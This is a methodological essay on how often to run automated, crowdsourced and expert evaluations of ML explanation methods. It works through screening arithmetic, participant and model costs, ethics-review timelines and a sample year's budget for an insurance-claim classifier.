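Supporters of a faithfulness metric can object, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, that the metric was never meant to match human preferences. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people may accept a heat map because it highlights the object they would have used, even if the network used something else, though it still considers human inspection useful for debugging. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) treats human explanations as an unsafe standard for the same reason. It cites a heat map of the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review. Researchers had presented the map as evidence for their method because it matched how people read the phrase, but the model may have read it differently.

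In the newsgroup data, one correct explanation misled people. The model had learned to associate words such as "thanks", "question" and "seminary" with Christianity because they were more common in that newsgroup. It confidently assigned a post from the atheism group to Christianity, and the explanation correctly highlighted these words. Removing a few of them changed the model's answer, so the explanation did well on the automated check, but most workers guessed that the model had answered "atheism".

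The objection is sound when people rate explanations for clarity, plausibility or satisfaction. A faithfulness metric's correlation with such ratings, high or low, is not evidence for or against the metric unless researchers use it to claim that people will find an explanation clear or useful. The objection does not apply to the pointing game, which compares heat maps with boxes drawn by people and so measures agreement with human expectations rather than faithfulness.

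Forward simulation is a more serious test because knowing what drives a model should help people predict its output. A low correlation with forward simulation results is a reason to doubt the metric if the explanations varied widely in quality, the scores were reliable and the participants could use the information. The newsgroup workers could not use it because they did not know how often each word appeared in the two groups. Showing them these frequencies would have tested whether the explanation was wrong or just incomplete.

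Researchers can also test a faithfulness metric without people by using a model for which they already know the correct explanation. Nguyen did this with logistic regression, where the weights give each word's exact contribution. On the newsgroup posts, the metric ranked the correct explanation first and random words last, with an average drop in probability of 0.234 for the exact ranking, 0.213 for LIME with 5,000 samples, 0.186 for LIME with 500 and 0.012 for random words. This is an easy case, because each word contributes separately to the model's score, whereas words can interact in a neural network. If a metric also passes this test on harder models but does not predict how well people perform, a team can still use it to check faithfulness, but not to decide which explanation to show people.

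## How often to run each tier

The usual rule is to run automated checks after every change to an explanation method, crowdsourced studies at set intervals, and expert studies before major decisions. The main reason is that a team can repeat a few minutes of computing every day but cannot take twenty doctors away from their patients every week. The rule doesn't specify how long the intervals should be, how many good explanations a team loses by screening, or when to test sooner than planned.

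### Where the rule comes from

*Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) gives the clearest published account of a tiered testing schedule. Husain, a consultant who helps companies build products on language models, describes three levels. Level 1 consists of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the product's output, such as whether a search for homes returns the expected number of listings. At Level 2, people and a language-model judge grade logged conversations. Level 3 is A/B testing, which gives different users different versions of the product and compares what they do. Husain bases how often he runs each level on its cost, which rises from one level to the next. He often runs Level 1 after every code change, Level 2 on a fixed schedule, and Level 3 only after significant changes to the product.

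Husain's main example is Lucy, an assistant for estate agents made by Rechat, which has hundreds of unit tests and keeps updating them as users run into new failures. For another product, he sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 outputs to grade every few days, and used the grades to improve the judge's prompt. He advises teams to read as much of the output as they can at first and rely more on sampling later. Level 2 can therefore run every few days at the start of a project and much less often once the judge's grades match people's.

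This is a practitioner's rule for products, not a finding about explanations. Husain doesn't compare schedules, and he writes that there is no strict formula for when to introduce each level. His levels only loosely match the three tiers. An A/B test records how ordinary users behave, usually many of them, whereas an expert study tests a few skilled people on cases with known answers. A shopping site can run an A/B test without recruiting anyone, but a sleep clinic with eight specialists has too few users for one.

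Explanation research appears to have no published schedule of its own. Doshi-Velez and Kim come closest when they argue that the three kinds of evaluation must inform one another. The needs of real tasks should shape the simplified tasks, and scores on automated proxies should reflect performance in real settings. They imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's performance in the cells. Researchers could look for patterns in the table to work out what makes tasks similar, then test these ideas in cheaper studies. This is a reason to keep returning to the expensive tier, but Doshi-Velez and Kim don't suggest how often. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks for not stating when to measure each aspect of an explanation, but they mean for which systems and users, not how often.

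Other fields divide the work similarly. Developers of machine translation systems score their daily changes automatically because human evaluation can take weeks. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranks the entries in a translation competition automatically so that the teams could start writing up their systems. It says that a ranking based on human evaluation will replace it. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes human evaluation as too expensive for choosing between versions of a dialogue model during development. It calls for automatic metrics to supplement human evaluation rather than replace it. The comparison with translation is limited because many translation metrics compare the output with a human translation, whereas researchers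 evaluating explanations seldom have a correct one to compare with.

### Three evaluations in the DARPA programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested explanations with people on a schedule in its explainable-AI programme. The programme began in May 2017 and funded 11 teams to develop explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha argue that researchers have to assess explanations by how they help users, which requires experiments with people, though they concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient.

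The programme had two phases, of 18 and 30 months. The schedule Gunning and Aha published in 2019 included three major evaluations, or one every 16 months on average. The teams also tested their prototypes in between. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, they presented results from pilot studies in May 2018, six months before the agency expected the first full evaluation. For that evaluation, each team was to test its system with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and compare it with a standard system that could not produce explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

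*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, gives a total of 12,700 participants. About 10,800 worked through a study unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk, and about 1,900 had a researcher guiding them in person or by video call. If the 11 development teams had shared the participants equally, each would have had about 980 unsupervised and 170 supervised participants over four years. The supervised participants weren't necessarily experts.

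Based on these numbers, a large programme can test with people repeatedly, mostly using the cheaper type of study. It is unclear whether 16 months is a good interval, because nobody compared it with another and the dates largely followed the programme's contract phases.

One team's experience is a reason to run some user studies before the end of a project. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how the team learned from its user studies that highly technical systems were difficult to explain to users who were not developers. In the final study, people played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations. The explanations helped them judge when the AI would do well, and their performance improved. If everyone saw the explanations last, some of the improvement may have come from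 practice.

### How many variants reach each tier

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the tiers should run at such different rates. Suppose a team produces 40 variants of its explanation method in a year, and 4 of them would help experts more than the current version does. The automated check passes 80% of these better variants and 30% of the others. The crowdsourced study then passes 80% of the better variants it receives and 10% of the others.

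| Stage | Better variants | Other variants | Total | Share that is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variants | 4 | 36 | 40 | 10% |
| After the automated check | 3.2 | 10.8 | 14 | 23% |
| After the crowdsourced study | 2.56 | 1.08 | 3.64 | 70% |

The automated check runs 40 times a year, about once every nine days. The 14 variants that pass would fit into quarterly crowdsourced studies of three or four variants each. About 4 variants reach the experts, enough for one or two studies a year. If the team had picked 4 variants at random for the experts, only 0.4 would have been better on average.

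Screening also rejects some of the better variants. On average, the automated check rejects 0.8 of the 4 better variants each year and the crowdsourced study rejects another 0.64, so 1.44 never reach an expert. Each better variant has a 64% chance of passing both tiers, so in about one year in seven, at most one of the four will reach the experts.

The result depends heavily on the first check. If the check passed 14 variants but gave no information about which ones help people, on average only 1.4 of them would be better, compared with 3.2 for the good check. The team would still pay for just as many crowd tests.

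| First check | Variants tested by the crowd | Better variants among them | Variants that reach experts | Share of these that is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 14 | 3.2 | 3.64 | 70% |
| Uninformative | 14 | 1.4 | 2.38 | 47% |
| None | 40 | 4 | 6.8 | 47% |

Without a first check, the team would test all 40 variants on crowd workers. More of the better variants would reach the experts (3.2 instead of 2.56), but so would more of the others. The good check therefore saves 26 crowd tests and 3 expert tests a year, but it also stops 0.64 better variants from reaching the experts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the prices of the tests and the value of a better explanation.

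These calculations assume that the two tiers' errors are independent, but the same bad explanations may do well in both. For example, a heat map that traces an object's outline might get a good automated score and also appeal to workers. If the crowdsourced study passed 20% of the unhelpful variants it received instead of 10%, the experts would get 4.72 variants, and only 54% of them would be better.

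In the extreme case, every variant that could pass the crowdsourced study also passes the automated check. The experts would then receive the same 6.8 variants as they would without the automated check, and 47% of those variants would be better. The automated check would still save 26 crowd tests, but it would not make the expert studies more productive.

The share of better variants also tends to fall as a method matures and the easy improvements run out. If only 1 of the 40 were better, the experts would get 1.8 variants a year, and 35% of these would be better. A team in that position should usually run expert studies less often, or require stronger crowd results before running one.

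A team can replace the invented pass rates with its own after a calibration study. Until then, it is safer to try several values and see whether the schedule still makes sense.

### Reasons to test sooner than planned

A scheduled study shows how explanations performed with a particular model, group of users and way of presenting the explanations. If any of these changes, the result may no longer apply.

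A new model is the most obvious case, but a model can also change without getting a new name. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes image models that consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. Stefanowski and his colleagues tried several ways of removing an unwanted concept from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. Most of them ended the network's reliance on such features, and the heat maps changed accordingly. Anyone who had learned from the earlier heat maps to expect the necktie error would then have been wrong about the model.

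Stefanowski warns that explanations built for a fixed model and dataset can also become outdated or misleading when the data drift. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that an extra 6,000 in income would have secured a loan. If the bank later updates its model because borrowers' circumstances have changed, the applicant may earn the extra money and still be refused. The bank can test for this with little effort by running the new model on old counterfactual explanations and counting how many still lead to a loan.

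When a system gets a new group of users, its automated scores stay the same, but the results of studies with people may change. Stefanowski reports a survey by Frackowiak in which 148 people chose the best explanations of an image model's answers from three methods. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, received 1,045 points, and ACE, which is based on concepts, received 763. But respondents with no experience of explainable AI preferred ACE. A team that had tested only experienced users would have reason to repeat the study before releasing its explanations to the public. The survey measured preference, so it doesn't show which method would have helped either group more.

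Changing an explanation's format can matter even when the information stays the same. In Frackowiak's pilot, the heat maps from different methods had such different styles that respondents were confused and found it hard to compare them. She redrew them all in one style for the main survey. An automated check that uses only the pixel scores would give the same result before and after this change.

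The last reason is that results from different tiers start to diverge. Suppose an automated score rises for three quarters in a row while people's accuracy stays at 74%. The team may be improving something that doesn't matter to people, or the score may have stopped distinguishing between good methods. Mehri and colleagues expect a similar shift in dialogue research. Early systems struggled to be fluent and relevant, but newer ones are generally better at both, so evaluation will probably focus more on qualities such as long-term coherence.

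Husain recommends that teams keep checking a language-model judge against human judgments even after the two agree. He also warns that raw agreement, like plain accuracy, can mislead when successes and failures are unequal in number. In the screening example, the team should instead report the share of better variants that the check passes (80%) and the share of passed variants that are better (23%).

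A team can include the same explanation in every crowdsourced study to tell whether the explanations or the participants have changed. If accuracy with that explanation drops from 74% to 68%, the likely cause is a different mix of workers or a new platform. The team should also decide in advance how large a gap will trigger an extra study, or it will be tempted to dismiss unwelcome gaps as noise.

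| Event | Automated check | Crowdsourced study | Expert study |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or edited model, or drifting data | Repeat on recent inputs | Repeat if the scores or the ranking change | Repeat before experts rely on the explanations for important decisions |
| New group of users | No need to repeat | Repeat if the new users are lay people | Repeat if they are specialists |
| New format | Repeat only if the content has changed | Repeat | Repeat if the format could affect experts' speed or errors |
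| Gap between the tiers | Repeat on inputs the team has not used before | Repeat with an unchanged explanation included | Run one if an important choice depends on which tier is right |

### The harm of testing too often

Frequent testing has drawbacks besides expense. The first is that a team that always uses the same test inputs will gradually select methods that suit those inputs. This happens even with automated checks, which are nearly free. Suppose 40 variants are equally good, but the choice of inputs shifts each one's score randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring variant will score about 0.043 above its true value on average, and this apparent gain will vanish on new inputs.

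There is evidence of the same problem in dialogue research. Mehri and colleagues cite a comparison by Yeh and colleagues in which many metrics did disproportionately well on the datasets their developers had used to evaluate them. They take this as a sign that researchers often tune metrics to a dataset unintentionally. In machine translation, Kocmi and colleagues warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that generate several candidate translations and choose between them using a quality estimate. If the estimate resembles the official metric, such a system may gain more on the metric than in human evaluation.

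The remedy is to use one set of inputs for everyday checks and another for variants about to enter a crowdsourced study. Even the second set gradually becomes less useful, because the team learns something about it each time they use it. Replacing part of it every few months counters this, while the remaining inputs allow comparison with earlier scores. Mehri and colleagues similarly suggest that a shared benchmark for dialogue metrics may need regular expansion.

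The same people may take part in more than one round of a crowdsourced study. Someone who learned in March how a model tends to answer will probably predict its answers better in June, whatever explanations they see. If returning workers score five percentage points higher than new workers and make up 40% of the June sample, average accuracy will rise by two points even if the explanations are no better.

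Researchers have dealt with repeat participants within a single set of experiments. *Let's Keep It Safe* (2019) stored each Mechanical Turk worker's ID with their assigned condition, so that a returning worker always saw the same one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested each worker on only one condition. A team that runs quarterly studies also needs a list of participants that covers the whole year, so that it can exclude earlier participants or, if the pool is too small, analyse them separately.

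More tests also produce more false positives. Suppose none of the 14 variants in the crowdsourced studies differs from the current explanation. If the tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/14 = 0.0036. To keep 80% power to detect an improvement from 60% to 70%, a study would then need about 635 independent judgements per condition instead of 353.

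A team can avoid most of that expense if it uses the crowdsourced study only to choose which variants to show experts, because the expert study will test them again. To publish the crowd result as a finding in its own right, the team should apply the correction or repeat the winning comparison with new workers and new items.

Fatigue is hard to control in online studies. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) warns that Mechanical Turk participants may have spent hours on unrelated studies, which can impair their performance. With experts, the team can cause fatigue by running studies too often. If an expert judges 20 cases in each of three conditions at three minutes per case, one study takes three hours. Two studies a year would take six hours, and monthly studies would take 36. Experts who are tired of the task may refuse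 to take part again, or they may skim the explanations, which would make a useful explanation look useless. Frequent studies also teach experts where the AI tends to fail, which makes them less representative of the colleagues who will eventually use it.

### Sampling the rejected variants

Screening with an automated metric may discard good ideas. If the metric underrates a whole type of explanation, no variant of that type will be tested with people. The team will never discover the mistake, because the studies with people include only variants that scored well on the metric.

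Researchers can solve this by sending a random sample of the rejected variants to the crowdsourced study along with those that passed. In the example, adding one of the 26 variants rejected each year to each quarterly study would raise the number tested from 14 to 18 a year. The sample has to be random because results for the rejected variants that researchers found most promising would not represent the rest. Researchers can still test a favourite, as long as they count it separately.

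Another option is to have people judge borderline cases. Mehri and colleagues describe an evaluator by Su and colleagues that collects human feedback when its confidence in a rating is low. For explanations, this would mean sending variants that score just below the pass mark to crowd workers. This may recover more good variants than a random sample would, but it can't reveal errors that a metric makes with high confidence.

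A sample of four rejected variants will seldom include a better one. All 26 rejected variants contain only 0.8 better ones on average, so the sample will contain about 0.12. Its main use is to test the metric. With a good check, 26% of the variants that passed it should also pass the crowdsourced study, compared with 12% of the rejected ones. With an uninformative check, both figures would be 17%.

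One year's sample is far too small to show such a difference. Even if all four rejected variants fail the crowdsourced study, the true pass rate among rejected variants could be as high as 53% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If all 12 fail over three years, the limit would be 22%. The team can learn more from the same studies by comparing participants' average accuracy between the two groups of variants than by counting passes and failures.

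Each sampled variant also represents 26/4 = 6.5 rejected ones, so any estimate for all 40 variants has to give it a weight of 6.5. Suppose four of the 14 variants that passed the check do well with the crowd, and so does one of the four sampled from the rejected ones. The weighted estimate is then that 6.5 rejected variants would have done well, compared with the four that passed the check. This is weak evidence against the check because it depends on a single variant. In the example, at least one of the four would pass the crowdsourced study in about 41% of years even though the check is good, and only about one in five of the rejected variants that pass would really be better.

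If a rejected variant unexpectedly does well, the team should therefore test it again on new workers. If it does well again, or if other rejected variants of the same type keep doing well, the team should stop using the metric to screen that type of explanation until a calibration study has shown what went wrong.

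## A year's schedule with its costs worked through

Suppose a company sells a classifier that flags suspicious insurance claims. Investigators at insurance firms decide whether to pay each flagged claim, refuse it or look into it further. A small team develops 40 variants of the explanations for these flags in a year. At the pass rates assumed earlier, 14 of them go on to crowd workers and about 4 to investigators. The team and its results are invented, but the prices for participants and language models are real and date from late 2026.

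### Unit prices and assumptions

According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, companies pay a fee of 42.857% on top of what participants earn, and universities and non-profits pay 33.3%. Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8. Connect, a rival platform, charges 40%, or 25% for academic and non-profit research, according to CloudResearch's *Changes to Connect Pricing*. Amazon Mechanical Turk was hardly cheaper for a study of this size, because its former fee was 20%, plus another 20% for tasks that ten or more people did, according to its *Pricing* page.

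Specialists' usual wage is a reasonable starting point for setting their pay. American claims adjusters, examiners and investigators earned an average of $38.69 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). This excludes overtime and benefits, and people may want more than their usual wage for extra work, so the example uses twice that rate.

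| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker's pay | $12 an hour, plus the 42.857% fee | Published |
| Crowd session | 20 minutes for 20 judgements, including practice | Assumed |
| Workers who fail the practice questions | Half, each paid $1 for five minutes | Assumed |
| Workers per condition after screening | 35 | Sample-size formula, with an assumed ICC of 0.05 |
| Investigator's pay | $77.38 an hour | Published wage, doubled by assumption |
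| Investigators per study | 20, for six hours each | Assumed |
| Researcher's time | $600 a day | Assumed |
| Classifier's speed and computing price | 100 runs a second at $2.50 an hour | Assumed |
| Language-model call | 1,500 tokens in, 300 tokens out | Assumed |

### The cost of each tier

For the automated check, the team explains 1,000 claims with each variant. If a variant works like LIME and needs 5,000 altered copies of each claim, producing the explanations takes 5 million runs of the classifier. Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency at five deletion levels adds 10,000 runs. The two steps together take about 14 hours and cost $35. The random baseline takes another 100,000 runs, but the team can reuse it for every variant until the classifier or the inputs change.

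The team also has two language models predict the classifier's answers from each explanation. It runs them in batches, which takes longer but halves the price. Each variant costs $3.00 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, and $3.30 with GPT-5.6 Terra, at the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*. The year's bill is 42 × $6.30 = $265, including one run without explanations and one with worthless ones. If the models wrote ten times as much before answering, the bill would be about $1,500.

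Crowd workers do forward simulation, predicting whether the classifier flagged each claim. In each condition, 35 workers finish and are paid $4 each, and another 35 fail the practice questions and are paid $1 each, for a total of $250 with the fee. The team tests its 14 variants in four rounds so that the three or four variants in each round can share two comparison groups, one with the current explanation and one with none. This takes 22 conditions in the year instead of the 42 needed for 14 separate studies. Adding one randomly chosen rejected variant to each round brings the total to 26 conditions, or $6,500. Four pilots with a dozen workers each cost another $274.

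The 20-minute estimate matters because Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median time participants actually take. If the median in the pilot is 30 minutes, the $4 reward comes to $8 an hour, and the team would have to raise it to $6 to keep to its $12 rate. Prolific also reserves the money for the full sample when a study starts, and pausing the study doesn't release it, so the team needs the whole round's budget in its account.

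Each of the two expert studies tests two new variants. Every investigator judges 20 claims in each of five conditions: without the classifier, with its flag alone, with the current explanation, and with each new variant. At three minutes per claim, this takes five hours, and training and a short interview take another hour. Together, the two studies use 240 hours of investigators' time, which costs $18,571. Each comparison between two conditions can reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about nine percentage points.

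| Tier | Tests in the year | Participants and computing | Researchers' time | Total | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check | 40 variants | $1,665 | 15 days, $9,000 | $10,665 | $267 |
| Crowdsourced study | 18 variants in 4 rounds | $6,774 | 32 days, $19,200 | $25,974 | $1,443 |
| Expert study | 4 variants in 2 studies | $18,571 | 60 days, $36,000 | $54,571 | $13,643 |
| All | | $27,010 | 107 days, $64,200 | $91,210 | |

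With a 10% reserve, the team needs about $100,000. Researchers' time makes up 70% of the cost before the reserve, but the number of days is a guess that each team should replace with a figure from its own records.

The specialists' profession can change the budget a great deal. *Radiologist pay, by workplace* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives radiologists' average wage as $172.99 an hour. At twice that rate, the same 240 hours would cost about $83,000, bringing the year's total to about $156,000 before the reserve. Prolific advises paying more to recruit people in well-paid jobs but warns that very high rewards may bias the sample.

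Reusing a study design saves more than finding a cheaper platform. The table assumes that the first crowd round takes 14 days of researchers' time and each later one 6, and that the first expert study takes 36 days and the second 24. Designing every study from scratch would add 36 days, or $21,600, which is more than three times what the team pays for all its crowd participants.

A team can also borrow a study design, such as one proposed by Stumpf and colleagues. Nurses choose which patient gets an available intensive-care bed, first unaided and then with an AI's ranking. Some nurses also see an explanation. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers would report performance separately for right and wrong advice. The insurance team could replace the patients with claims and keep most of the measures and questionnaires. Stumpf and colleagues only proposed the design at a seminar,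 so the team would still have to pilot it.

### Approval times and the calendar

Ethics review is the hardest lead time to predict. American universities usually have three levels of review: exempt for the lowest-risk studies, expedited for other low-risk ones, and full board for the rest. At UCCS, a university in Colorado, 67% of reviews in fiscal 2026 were exempt and 3% went to the full board. Exempt and expedited reviews took 12.5 working days on average, according to its *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

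Other institutions are slower or less consistent. One board at the University of Michigan (2026) took a median of 18 days for expedited reviews in fiscal 2024 and 33 days in fiscal 2025. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, the monthly median ranged from 24 to 51 days over 13 months. Medians are a poor basis for a schedule because half of all reviews take longer. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives a median of 22 days for full-board reviews in the third quarter of 2026, but the slowest took 109 days.

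The team should ask for one approval that covers all the crowd rounds and another for both expert studies, then submit each new set of variants as an amendment. In Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025), the median expedited review took 36 days for a new study and 6 days for an amendment to an existing one.

The calendar assumes that the team can use a university's ethics board and that both protocols qualify for exempt or expedited review. It allows eight weeks for review of the expert protocol, which is longer than UT Southwestern's slowest monthly median for expedited reviews. The team produces one variant a week for 40 weeks, which leaves time for a second expert study before the year ends.

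| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Run the automated baselines and the first weekly check; submit the crowd protocol |
| 10 | Submit the expert protocol; ask insurers to release staff |
| 11–13 | Crowd round 1: pilot, main study, analysis |
| 18 | Invite investigators, once the board has approved the protocol |
| 21–23 | Crowd round 2 |
| 24 | Submit an amendment with the first two variants for investigators |
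| 26–29 | Expert study 1 |
| 31–33 | Crowd round 3 |
| 36 | Invite investigators for the second study |
| 40 | Run the last weekly check |
| 41–43 | Crowd round 4 |
| 44 | Submit an amendment with the next two variants |
| 46–49 | Expert study 2 |
| 50–52 | Analyse the results, compare the tiers and plan the next year |

Collecting the crowd data is the quickest part. According to Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast*, responses can start arriving within hours. But investigators need months of notice because their employers have to agree. The second study should use new investigators if possible.

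### A tenth of the budget

With $10,000, a team can't simply run a tenth of every test. Two investigators would tell it almost nothing about accuracy, and designing a study takes nearly as long for a small sample as for a large one. The following plan keeps the automated check and one crowd round of a useful size:

| Work | Participants and computing | Researchers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
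| Automated checks of 12 variants, with existing code | $506 | 4.5 days, $2,700 | $3,206 |
| One crowd round with two variants, the current explanation and none | $1,069 | 6 days, $3,600 | $4,669 |
| Watching three investigators use the better variant for two hours each | $464 | 2 days, $1,200 | $1,664 |
| All | $2,039 | 12.5 days, $7,500 | $9,539 |

The team can still report how faithful its explanations are compared with random ones, and whether they help lay people predict the classifier's output. It can no longer claim that the explanations make investigators more accurate, faster or better at rejecting wrong flags. The three sessions can reveal a confusing label or a missing piece of information, but not how often either causes errors.

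The team also can't check its automated screening, because two variants are too few for a calibration study and the crowd round includes none of the variants that the automated score rejected. If the classifier changes, the team has to repeat the crowd round or withdraw the claim.

If the only claim that matters is about investigators, the team could spend everything on them instead. Eight investigators working in three conditions for four hours each would cost $2,476, and 12 days of researchers' time would bring the total to $9,676. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so this makes sense only if the team expects a very large effect.

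### When the three tiers disagree

Suppose that the full-budget team compares a new variant with the current explanation in its first expert study and finds this:

| Measure | Current explanation | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Crowd workers' correct predictions | 65% | 66% |
| Investigators' correct decisions | 78% | 78% |
| Investigators' time per claim | 170 seconds | 196 seconds |

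The team shouldn't release the variant. An investigator who handles 100 claims would lose about 43 minutes a week, with no sign of better decisions. The team still needs to find out why the cheaper tests didn't predict this, starting with the possible explanation it can check with existing data.

**The crowd study may have had too few judgements.** Each condition had 700, equivalent to about 359 independent ones, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +8 points. This rules out the ten-point gain that the study was designed to detect, but not a gain of five. A repeat that could reliably detect an improvement from 65% to 70% would need 134 workers per condition and cost about $1,900 in total. If it found a clear gain, the first study was too small, and the team would need larger samples whenever a gain of that size matters. If the size of the slowdown varied between investigators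 with a standard deviation of 40 seconds, the interval for the slowdown would be about 7 to 45 seconds, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for it.

The crowdsourced study may have missed the problem because its task differed from the investigators' work. Workers predicted the classifier's answer, whereas investigators decided what to do with a claim. To test this, the team can time new workers on a simplified version of the investigators' decision, showing each worker the flag and one of the two explanations. Testing both explanations costs $500. If workers also take longer with the new explanation without deciding better, the prediction task failed to detect the problem, and the team should use the decision task in later rounds.

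The team should also split the investigators' results by whether the flag was right. If the investigators spent most of the extra time on wrong flags and caught more of them, the variant may be worth keeping for difficult claims. But the classifier is wrong on 4 of every 20 claims, which gives only 80 judgements of those claims per condition, so this result would justify another study rather than a release.

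**Lay workers may be the wrong participants.** They may not know what a billing code means, for example, and so can't use an explanation that depends on it. The team can test this by giving investigators the workers' prediction task. Stumpf and colleagues include a similar task as an optional extra after the main decisions. If 20 investigators each predicted ten claims with each explanation, the task would take five hours in total and cost $387, but it could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. If investigators predict better with the new variant and workers don't, the team should recruit people with insurance experience for later rounds or give workers a glossary. Asking workers to act as investigators is unlikely to be enough. Stumpf and colleagues think that online participants can plausibly act as job applicants but have doubts about them acting as hiring managers.

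**The team may have tuned the variant to the metric.** The new variant may just suit the 1,000 claims that the team uses every week. Scoring both explanations on 1,000 new claims would cost about $70. If the lead of 0.11 shrinks to 0.02, most of it came from picking a variant that happened to suit the old claims. The team should then replace its test claims and rescore the other recent variants before testing any more with people. If the lead survives on new claims but disappears when the team replaces deleted words in a different way, the team had tuned the variant to the deletion method and should stop screening by this score alone until a calibration study supports it.

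Several of these causes may be present at once, or the team may find none. If it finds none, the variant is probably more faithful than the current explanation but no more useful to investigators. The team could still keep it for auditors, who need to know what the classifier relies on and can spend the extra 26 seconds.

### A checklist for judging another team's evaluation

A reader who did not run the tests can ask for seven things. The first is a precise claim, because researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. In a preliminary review that Stumpf and colleagues include, Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications.

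| Item | Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who can do what better with the explanation, and by how much? | The team claims only that the explanation is "interpretable" or "trusted" |
| Tier | Did the team test that claim directly? | An automated score or a language model stands in for the people concerned |
| Baselines | How well did people do without the explanation, and how did a random one score? | The only comparison is between people with no AI and people with the AI and its explanation |
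| Participants | Who took part, how did the team recruit them, and how many refused or failed the screening? | Students or crowd workers stand in for specialists |
| Sample size | How many people and how many different cases were there, and what difference could the study detect? | The team treats a non-significant result from a small study as proof of no effect |
| Date of the last human test | Have the model, the users or the format changed since then? | Only the automated scores are newer than the current model |
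| Dropped results | How many variants, metrics and participants did the team leave out, and had it set the rules in advance? | The team reports one variant and one metric and gives no count of the others |
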